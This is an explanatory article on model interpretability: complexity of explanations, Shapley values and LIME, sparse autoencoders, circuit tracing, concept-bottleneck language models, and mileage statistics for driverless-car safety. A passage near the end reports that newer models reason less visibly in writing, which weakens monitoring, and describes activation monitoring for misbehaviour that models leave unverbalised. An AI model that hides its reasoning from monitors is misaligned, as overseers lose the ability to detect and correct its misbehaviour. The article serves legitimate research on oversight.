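Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions fall into an easier complexity class. By this standard, neural networks are the least interpretable, but trees and linear models can't be ranked against each other because each is easier for one of the questions. They also proved that networks with 36 layers are less interpretable than networks with 6, given a limit on the precision of the weights and an unproved assumption about complexity classes. This supports the claim that growth harms interpretability,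 at least when networks grow in depth. But the result concerns worst cases, and they don't present their standard as the correct definition of interpretability. A computer can quickly explain a decision by a tree with a million branches, even though no person could read the tree. The entries marked "hard" also depend on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

A sufficient set must guarantee the classifier's decision even for combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man of eighty. Amir and colleagues show that this can make explanations misleading, since a set may fail this test only because of impossible patients. The usual remedy is to add a second model that recognises realistic inputs. But the explanation must then account for that model too, and if the second model is a neural network, explaining even a small decision tree becomes NP-hard.

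### When simple models are combined

Many models for tabular data are ensembles, in which several smaller models vote. A random forest, for example, consists of many decision trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) found that voting makes all the questions in the table hard, even if every tree is tiny.

Using fewer trees does help. For most of the questions, the time needed grows roughly as mᵏ, where k is the number of trees and m is the number of end points in each, because an algorithm may have to consider every combination of one end point per tree. Three trees with 100 end points each have a million combinations, while a hundred trees with 8 each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, despite having fewer than three times as many end points in total. Developers who want explanations should therefore prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones.

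Linear models lose their advantage much sooner. Even in an ensemble of two, it is hard to find the smallest change or check a sufficient set. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. One linear model can test whether a total is at least the target and another whether it is at most the target, so together they can test for equality. Two linear models with forty inputs each have only 82 parameters in total. A good solver might still handle models of that size, because the result describes how the difficulty grows with the number of inputs, but it shows that a model can have few parameters and still be hard to explain.

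Additive models are a popular compromise between linear models and networks. They compute a separate curve for each input and add up the results:

score = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + β₂f₂(x₂) + … + βₙfₙ(xₙ)

A doctor can look at each curve to see, for example, how risk rises with age. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) examines when a computer can explain the decisions of these models efficiently. To find the smallest change or the smallest sufficient set, the computer needs the highest and lowest points of every curve. If each input has a short list of possible values, such as ten age bands, it can try them all. If the inputs are continuous, finding these points is still easy for smooth curves made of cubic pieces, but it becomes hard when each curve is a neural network or an ensemble of trees.

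The same study found that explaining a model's score can be easier than explaining its decision. For a smooth additive model that gives a risk score of 0.7, an algorithm can quickly calculate how much each input contributed to the score. Calculating how much each input contributed to the yes-or-no recommendation is #P-complete, because applying a threshold to the score removes the additivity that makes the first calculation easy. Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by grouping inputs into bands and rounding the model's coefficients.

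### Sampling and its errors

The contributions in that calculation are Shapley values, which come from game theory. They share out the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep the patient's values and the rest vary.

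In the points system, five of the eight possible patients are admitted, so the average output is 5/8. This patient's output is 1, so her three signs share the difference of 3/8. If the signs are revealed one at a time, low oxygen raises the average by 3/8 if it comes first, by 1/4 if it comes second, and by nothing if it comes last, since the decision is certain by then. The mean of these increases is 5/24. Low blood pressure and confusion get 2/24 each, so low oxygen receives a little over half the credit.

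Calculating exact Shapley values for 20 inputs involves 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and each extra input doubles the number. A decision tree's structure allows a much faster exact calculation if the inputs are statistically independent. For an arbitrary model, the usual method is KernelSHAP. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) explains that KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the subsets and estimates the values by regression. According to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), the method favours subsets that are almost empty or almost complete, because these influence the values most.

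Sampling can still take a lot of computing time, though. In tests reported in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025), methods limited to 500 subsets took about 30 seconds per decision, and the number of samples needed rose sharply with the number of inputs. An exact method designed for one family of models took about two seconds.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which also works by sampling. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of features removed, and runs the classifier on them. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. This linear model has only a few terms, which serve as the explanation.

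Explaining a decision takes roughly as much computation as running the model once for each copy, so the amount rises with the size of the model. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a decision by a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about 10 minutes to explain one by Inception, an image network. Both times date from 2016 and would be much lower on current hardware, but they would still scale in the same way.

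A linear approximation can also be wrong in ways that more samples won't fix. If all eight patients in the points system count equally, the best linear fit is

0.75 × low oxygen + 0.25 × low blood pressure + 0.25 × confusion

The linear fit ranks the signs correctly. But for a patient with low blood pressure, confusion and normal oxygen, it gives 0.5 while the model outputs 1, because it misses that the two lesser signs are sufficient together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is strongly non-linear, and suggest reporting how well the approximation fits. Sampling also introduces random error, so two runs on the same patient may produce different reasons. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found enough statistical uncertainty in LIME's results that users should take it into account.

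### Training a model to explain another

Explaining the output of a language model takes more queries. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which sentences in a prompt had led a model to write a particular sentence of its answer, using only the model's input and output text. Their prompts averaged about 15 sentences, and there are 32,768 ways to keep or remove the sentences of a 15-sentence prompt. LIME consistently used all 1,000 queries they allowed it per prompt.

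Their alternative was to train a surrogate, a separate and much smaller network that predicts which sentences matter. They first trained a scoring network to distinguish genuine pairs of prompts and answers from mismatched ones, then used its scores to train a second network to select the relevant sentences. Collecting the training data took 20,000 queries to the language model, but generating explanations afterwards required no more. Counting only queries, the surrogate matches LIME at 20 prompts and uses fewer beyond that.

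To measure what this shortcut gives up, Rezaee and colleagues ran the language model again, once with only the selected sentences and once with those sentences removed. A good selection should preserve the original output sentence in the first case and lose it in the second, so they subtracted one result from the other. These are the scores for biographies that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, wrote from lists of facts:

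| How they judged whether the sentence survived | LIME | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the new text implies it | 0.131 | 0.108 |
| Similarity in meaning to the closest new sentence | 0.301 | 0.023 |
| Probability the model gives to the original wording | 0.421 | 0.124 |

The surrogate's score is less than a fifth lower than LIME's on the first measure and more than nine tenths lower on the second. Rezaee and colleagues consider the first measure the best and attribute LIME's lead on the others to overlapping wording. Even if they are right, the size of the loss is uncertain enough that an auditor should measure it for the task at hand.

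The surrogate is also specific to one language model and one task. An organisation that replaces its model twice a year would need to train a new surrogate each time, and would save queries only if it explained more than 20 outputs per version. The surrogate explains an output without querying the language model about that case, so its explanation can only reflect what usually matters in prompts of that kind.

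### Using a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers shouldn't explain opaque models when the stakes are high. A separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the user doesn't know which. It may also agree with the model but give the wrong reason. For example, a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history could be approximated by one that uses race, because race is correlated with both. The approximation would then suggest that the model used race when it hadn't.

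Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful variables in a table. For such data, this weakens developers' usual justification for opaque models, which is their accuracy. For example, US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about equally accurate. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

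The comparison with COMPAS shows that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy, but it is only weak evidence against large models such as neural networks. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 competition on credit risk is more relevant. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models did just as well on the data, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

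Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The team improved performance much more by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. Simple models also reduce clerical errors because staff have fewer factors to enter. If staff enter 130 factors on each form, with a 1 percent chance of a mistake in each factor, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

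Rudin argues on theoretical grounds that many models usually fit limited data almost equally well, and that a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one. Finding it can take a lot of computation, since choosing the best short list of rules is a hard problem. For the Broward County data, though, a specialised algorithm found the optimal list in under a minute. Rudin suggests that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require developers to report the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative.

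The case is much weaker for images, because a short rule about individual pixels means nothing to a radiologist. Rudin's best example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a particular sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from, but harder to train. People can see which parts it matched but still have to trust its measure of similarity. Text poses a similar problem, because a model that reads doctors' notes doesn't start with a table of meaningful variables, and no list of three rules could replace it. Rudin's advice therefore suits the admission model, whose forty inputs come from a patient's record, much better than a chest X-ray classifier or a language model.

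### Validation in place of explanation

Regulators could require evidence of good results instead of explanations when nobody can interpret a model. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that validation should be central to regulation. They consider validation cheaper and easier to apply at scale, and they cite research in which explanations made people more willing to trust incorrect advice. They propose testing before and after deployment, independent evaluators, and liability for developers whose systems fail.

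Validation has a practical advantage as models grow, since comparing predictions with outcomes takes about the same effort whatever is inside the model. But Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel make a legal and economic argument and don't measure the cost of validation or explanation. They also warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and would still require explanations where the cost is reasonable.

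The main weakness of validation is that test data often contain the same flaws as the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was 94 percent accurate on test messages it was not trained on. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The test messages came from the same collection, so using the word improved its accuracy on them too.

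The same thing can happen in medicine. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a data set in which patients' identification numbers correlated strongly with their diagnoses. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", printed on some images to indicate the type of machine. Sicker patients are more likely to be X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, so using the word can improve a model's accuracy at one hospital and reduce it at another. Rudin concedes that even a separate explanation would have exposed this problem.

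Validation at a second hospital could reveal such a fault, but only if the misleading clue is absent there or means something different. It would show that accuracy had fallen, but not why. An explanation can identify the clue before then, even if it isn't perfectly faithful to the model. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, people with no expertise in machine learning used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data. A developer looking for faults can examine a few dozen approximate explanations and investigate anything odd, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient has only one explanation and can't tell whether it is wrong.

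## Reading the inside of a large language model

LIME and Shapley values work from a model's inputs and outputs. A researcher who can also see the model's activations, the intermediate numbers its units compute, can try to follow the computation itself. Most such work analyses language models after training. Some researchers prefer to train a model so that part of its computation uses concepts people already know.

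### Why one neuron has several meanings

Language models are hard to interpret partly because their units, or neurons, often don't each stand for one thing. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale up to 14. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about what it did.

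The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model with more concepts than neurons lets the concepts overlap. Suppose a model has two neurons and represents three topics by these pairs of activations:

Paris: (1, 0)
tax law: (0, 1)
chess: (0.7, 0.7)

The first neuron is active for both Paris and chess, so its value alone doesn't identify the topic, but the two neurons' values together do. The model can mistake the topic only if Paris and tax law come up together at a strength of 0.7 each, because that produces the same pair of values as chess. If that rarely happens, the overlap causes few errors. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, found that superposition can arise naturally in training when each useful concept appears in only a small part of the data.

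A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It has many more units than the layer it studies, and each of these units, called a feature, has its own direction dᵢ in the space of activations. For a list of activations x, it computes

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)
x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where fᵢ is the activity of feature i, and eᵢ and bᵢ are numbers learned in training. Training minimises

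‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of x, and the second penalises total activity, so that few features are active at once. In the example, the autoencoder can rebuild (0.7, 0.7) from chess at strength 1 or from Paris and tax law at 0.7 each. The penalty favours chess because its total activity is 1, compared with 1.4 for the other two combined. Researchers then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

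An early autoencoder of this kind split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, Anthropic trained one with 34 million features. About two thirds never became active, and the reconstruction captured only around 65 percent of the variation in activations in the one layer it covered. Rare concepts need the largest autoencoders. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. They expected finding every feature in every layer to take far more computing than training Claude had. In 2024, Google DeepMind also trained more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, using about 15 percent of the computing that had gone into training the 9-billion-parameter version.

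It's also uncertain whether the features exist in the model itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which autoencoders with different random starting points found different features in the same model. On some standard tests, autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones. An auditor who finds a feature for deception therefore needs to check whether changing it changes the model's behaviour.

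### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one answer. Researchers make one by replacing parts of the model with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of the part they replace instead of reproducing their input. The blog post *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes how to do this for every layer of GPT-2, a small older model. The method uses separate transcoders for the calculations that choose which earlier tokens to consult, for the information taken from those tokens, and for the neurons. In the first kind, only about 10 to 20 features are active per token.

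The researchers run one prompt and hold fixed which tokens the model consults. Each feature's input is then a simple sum, in which

contribution of feature s to feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. The researchers discard the small contributions, group similar features and draw the rest as a graph. Anything the transcoders fail to reproduce appears in the graph as an error term without a meaning.

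Anthropic's best-known example is a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the original model answered "Sacramento", which showed that the state features in the path influenced its answer.

In 2025, Anthropic studied its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement model with 30 million features. Its researchers needed a few hours to understand the graph of the computation for a prompt of a few dozen words, and they got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At three hours per prompt, each satisfying account took about twelve hours, and it covered only part of the computation. A patient's record can run to thousands of words, so tracing every answer of a hospital's language model by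 hand would be infeasible, though an auditor could trace a few suspicious ones.

An attribution graph also applies to only one prompt. To describe what a model does in general, researchers would have to read its weights, which are the same for every prompt. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this would be difficult even with perfect features. The features interact through a channel with fewer dimensions than there are features, so they overlap there too. As a result, two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that looks important but does nothing useful. The team had to use a one-layer model to study such weights in detail.

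### Searching for circuits, and proving them

A circuit is a part of a network that can produce some behaviour by itself. Researchers usually want a small one, because it's easier to understand. They look for it by removing components, which means fixing their activations at zero or an average, and checking whether the output stays the same.

In 2025, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this search are intractable for ordinary multilayer networks, including versions that require only an approximate answer. Like the results on explanations by Barceló and colleagues, these concern worst cases. Adolfi and co-authors also found easier goals, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one component it can't do without, though it may also contain many unnecessary ones.

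*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares how many checks different goals require. For a network of 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 10 checks, because the search can halve the possibilities each time. Trying to remove each component once takes 1,000 checks. Repeating this until no single component can be removed may take up to a million.

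Even that may not give the smallest circuit. One of their examples has six components, whose outputs depend on two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1:

v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six outputs with ⊕, and since equal terms cancel, the result is x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} also gives x₂. Removing any one of the three breaks it, so it seems minimal, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which is enough on its own. The circuit {v₂, v₄} gives x₂ as well and shares no component with {v₁}, so two researchers could find completely different circuits for one behaviour and both be right.

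Most methods check a circuit only on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead proved that their circuits agree with the network, within a tolerance, for every input in a small region around each sample. They joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then had α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, bound the difference between the two outputs. They ran both approaches on four small vision networks:

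| Images | Time with samples | Time with proofs | Sampled circuits that stayed faithful | Components, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes | 46.5% | 16 and 19 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes | 19.2% | 13 and 16 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes | 27.6% | 29 and 30 |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes | 9.5% | 6 and 7 |

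Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region, while the proved ones were faithful throughout and only slightly larger. But the proofs took thousands of times as long, and they depend on verifiers that can't yet handle large language models, so a circuit in a language model is still a hypothesis that researchers have tested on some examples.

### Building the concepts in

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs avoid the search by choosing the concepts before training. Their Steerling-8B, the largest model they trained this way, has 8 billion parameters. It generates text by filling in masked tokens, in blocks of 64. The masking makes it easier to test the effect of an input word. LIME deletes words, which may produce text unlike anything in a model's training data, but Steerling was trained on masked text, so a researcher can mask a word instead.

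To build a list of concepts, the Steerling team had a language model assign some 500 million tags to 44 million short passages, then sorted the tags into about 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to a sarcastic tone. A smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters then labelled 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, only roughly 2 percent of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train Steerling. In a small blind test, people shown the words typical of a concept rated how well different names fit it. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 for the closest wrong names.

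The concepts enter the model in a layer between the transformer, which does most of the work, and the final step that scores each possible token. The transformer's output at each position is a list of numbers h, and the concept layer splits it into three parts:

h = known + unknown + residual

The known part is a sum over the 33,000 named concepts, each with a learned direction and an activity between 0 and 1. The unknown part has the same form but uses about three times as many concepts, which are unnamed and which the model learns on its own. The residual is what remains. Because the final step is linear, each token's score is the sum of the contributions from these three parts, and researchers can calculate exactly how much the concept "tax law" contributed to it.

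The sum is exact because of how the residual is defined, and it would be exact for any set of concepts, even random ones. Training therefore has to make the concepts meaningful. It rewards the model for predicting text, recognising the labelled concepts in a passage, keeping the residual small, and keeping the unknown part from duplicating the known part. Early in training, the developers also feed the correct labels into the final step in place of the model's predictions, so that the model doesn't learn to encode other information in those predictions.

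### How the cost and the metrics change with scale

To find out what the concept layer costs, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models across three orders of magnitude of compute. Two families generated text one token at a time and two by filling in masks, with and without concepts. For each of four compute budgets per family, they trained between four and six sizes, giving the smaller models more text so that the total stayed about the same. They then fitted the formula

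L(P, D) = L∞ + A/Pᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text, P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters stand for fitted constants.

The fit from the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats per token for Steerling, which was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The actual loss was 2.72, which means the model gave the correct token about 10 percent less probability, on average, than predicted. A straight-line extrapolation missed by 0.47 nats. The prediction supports the claim that the concept layer's performance penalty doesn't grow uncontrollably with scale, but it doesn't show that there is no penalty. The fit also leaves the limit L∞ very uncertain, from 0.14 to 2.47 nats. An earlier attempt to discourage neurons from mixing meanings, by changing the activation function, made models perform as if they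 were 30 to 50 percent smaller and hurt larger models more.

Steerling scored within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Pretraining took 161,000 GPU-hours on A100 processors, and a shorter training run followed to repair weaknesses in mathematics, code and general knowledge.

Madsen and colleagues measured interpretability in four ways, and all four measures improved with compute in both families that had a concept layer. They predicted Steerling's results once from total compute alone and once from parameters and tokens separately:

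| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in recognising concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the score outside the residual (at most 1) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it favours (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

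The team's description of the overlap as better than predicted holds for the prediction from compute. But the overlap was two and a half times too high by the prediction from parameters and tokens, which fitted the small models more closely. It had also risen sharply in the last third of pretraining, to a peak of about 2.7. The team attributes this to a training schedule that masked too much of the text while withdrawing the correct labels, an effect that hadn't appeared in the small trials. Larger models may tend to do better on these measures, but training for longer didn't always improve the results.

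The small models may also make the trend look stronger than it is. Every model used the same list of concepts, so the concept layer accounted for about 89 percent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but 4 percent in Steerling. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the layer's large share of the smallest models raised their losses and made the improvement with scale look steeper. It could also have affected the interpretability metrics.

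### What the metrics leave out

The share of the score outside the residual counts known concepts, which have names, together with unknown ones, so an auditor can't use it to tell how much of an answer people could understand. If the known concepts contribute 1 point to a word's score, the unknown concepts 7 and the residual 1, the share is 8/9, or 89 percent. That is slightly above Steerling's share, even though the known concepts contributed only 11 percent of the score.

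The low error in recognising concepts is easy to achieve because nearly all the 33,000 concepts are absent from any one passage. If ten are present, a program that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have an error of about 0.003 without reading the passage. A better test would measure how often the model finds the concepts that are present.

A language model judges the match between names and words, using only the words that each concept makes more likely. A concept named "sports" could therefore pass while also carrying information about a person's gender, which Madsen and colleagues call leakage. The measure of overlap wouldn't detect this leakage, because it compares the known part with the unknown part and detects only linear relationships.

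The team also tested whether changing a concept changed the text. After pretraining, they strengthened 72 randomly chosen concepts one at a time. This made the concept more present in the text than asking for it in the prompt did (an average of 1.07 compared with 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 2), but the writing was worse (0.97 compared with 1.59, also from 0 to 2). About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. They had not trained the model on such changes, and they added a training phase for this to the later run.

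The largest gap is that the concept layer, which sits behind the transformer, shows which concepts led to a word but not how the transformer produced those concepts. If Steerling recommended the wrong drug because "penicillin allergy" was inactive, an auditor could see that but would still have to find out why the concept was inactive. Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantee covers particular questions about the output but doesn't make the whole model understandable.

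### A few readable checkpoints

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that auditors don't need the whole model to be readable if its computation passes through several checkpoints that they can understand and change, with predictable effects on what follows. For example, a customer-service system could show the refund amount before paying it, so that a person or a program can stop an excessive refund.

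Yang rejects weaker requirements because an explanation produced afterwards comes too late to prevent harm, and because the reasoning a model writes out may not match its internal computation. A single checkpoint, like Steerling's concept layer, shows only one of many stages in a calculation, so it may not reveal where an error began. Yang rejects stronger requirements because of superposition, which lets a model represent far more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The model would lose most of that capacity if every direction had to have one clear meaning.

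The proposal suits tasks with known intermediate results, such as a diagnosis followed by a dose. The checkpoints are less clear when a model summarises a medical history. Yang admits that existing models of this kind are small and limited to narrow tasks, and that nobody has built a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a language model's knowledge. The computation between checkpoints remains opaque, so an auditor would also need evidence that nothing important bypasses them. For now, the proposal is an argument about design, because there is no large model of this kind to test it on.

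### Whether larger models are harder to read

The main human study of this question, by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues in 2023, used vision models. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that didn't, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 130,000 answers on nine models showed that neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and some were harder.

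Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since re-examined GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, which researchers had taken as evidence of superposition. Cammarata applied others' architectural improvements for helping deep layers learn, kept the network's size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of those neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable, though smaller ones had one neuron for many kinds of car and larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. This suggests that architecture matters more than size, but Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and didn't repeat the human test.

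In 2023, a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. The percentages depend on what counts as one function, and the tools have improved along with the models, so the rise since 2023 doesn't measure the effect of model size.

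*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tested such claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in the model's expert layers, and its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and a second model used the description to predict, with 95 percent accuracy, whether the neuron would be active in a passage. This test was relatively easy because the comparison passages were random text, which seldom resembles what activates a particular neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and simulated it from its description, which repaired 73 percent of the damage that they considered repairable. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, and some neurons had several unrelated meanings.

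If these findings hold up, they weaken both the case for sparse autoencoders and Yang's objection to making a whole model readable, since both rest on superposition. But being able to read individual neurons doesn't make the whole model readable. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so if 3 percent can't be explained, roughly 50,000 remain unexplained. The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of neurons. Agents can write the descriptions, which removes much of the human labour, but someone still has to work out which neurons matter for a given answer.

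A different kind of evidence suggests that more capable models are becoming harder to oversee. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for problems. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons involve capability and training methods as well as size, so they don't show that the number of parameters is the cause.

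This was one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities during 2026. Its main goal had been to break models down into parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why models misbehaved and monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. By contrast, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of full understanding and points to progress in finding simpler circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour faithfully.

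Newer monitoring methods can be much simpler than an attribution graph. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear calculation per layer to list the concepts a model is representing as it works. In their preliminary tests, it detected intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. Such a method could run on many more answers than a person could trace, but it requires access to the model's activations, which outside auditors often lack.

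## How many miles show that a driverless car is safe

Outsiders can count a driverless car's crashes without access to the inner workings of its software. Crash counts are often the best evidence available, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so nobody can prove that the car will always recognise one. Regulators, insurers and researchers therefore judge driverless cars largely by their record. The rarer the harm, the more miles of driving they need to assess it, however many parameters the software has.

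### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same probability p of causing some event, such as a death, in every mile it drives. The chance that n miles pass without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of p that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

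p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a car completes n trips without a crash, the 95 percent upper limit on its crash rate is 3/n per trip. After 300 trips without a crash, for example, the limit is one crash per 100 trips. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trips are too few to show that.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to American roads, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles, all without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the death rate has since varied between about 1.1 and 1.4. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the required distance falls to 224 million miles. If one death occurs along the way, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the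 275 million miles become 435 million.

### Showing that a car is better than a human driver

A clean record of 275 million miles would show only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is better by a given amount takes much longer, as Kalra and Paddock's figures make clear:

| What the miles should show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
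|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 percent below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The numbers in the last row are so large because random variation can hide a small difference. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths, and cars that are 20 percent safer would have about 43. A count of 43 typically varies by its square root, about 6.6, so the gap of 11 is barely large enough to be convincing. In half of such trials, chance would make the gap smaller and the test would miss a real improvement. Detecting the improvement four times out of five takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

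The distance needed depends heavily on how much safer the car is. By the same formula, a car that is 5 percent safer would need to drive 215 billion miles, while one that halves the death rate would need to drive about 1.1 billion.

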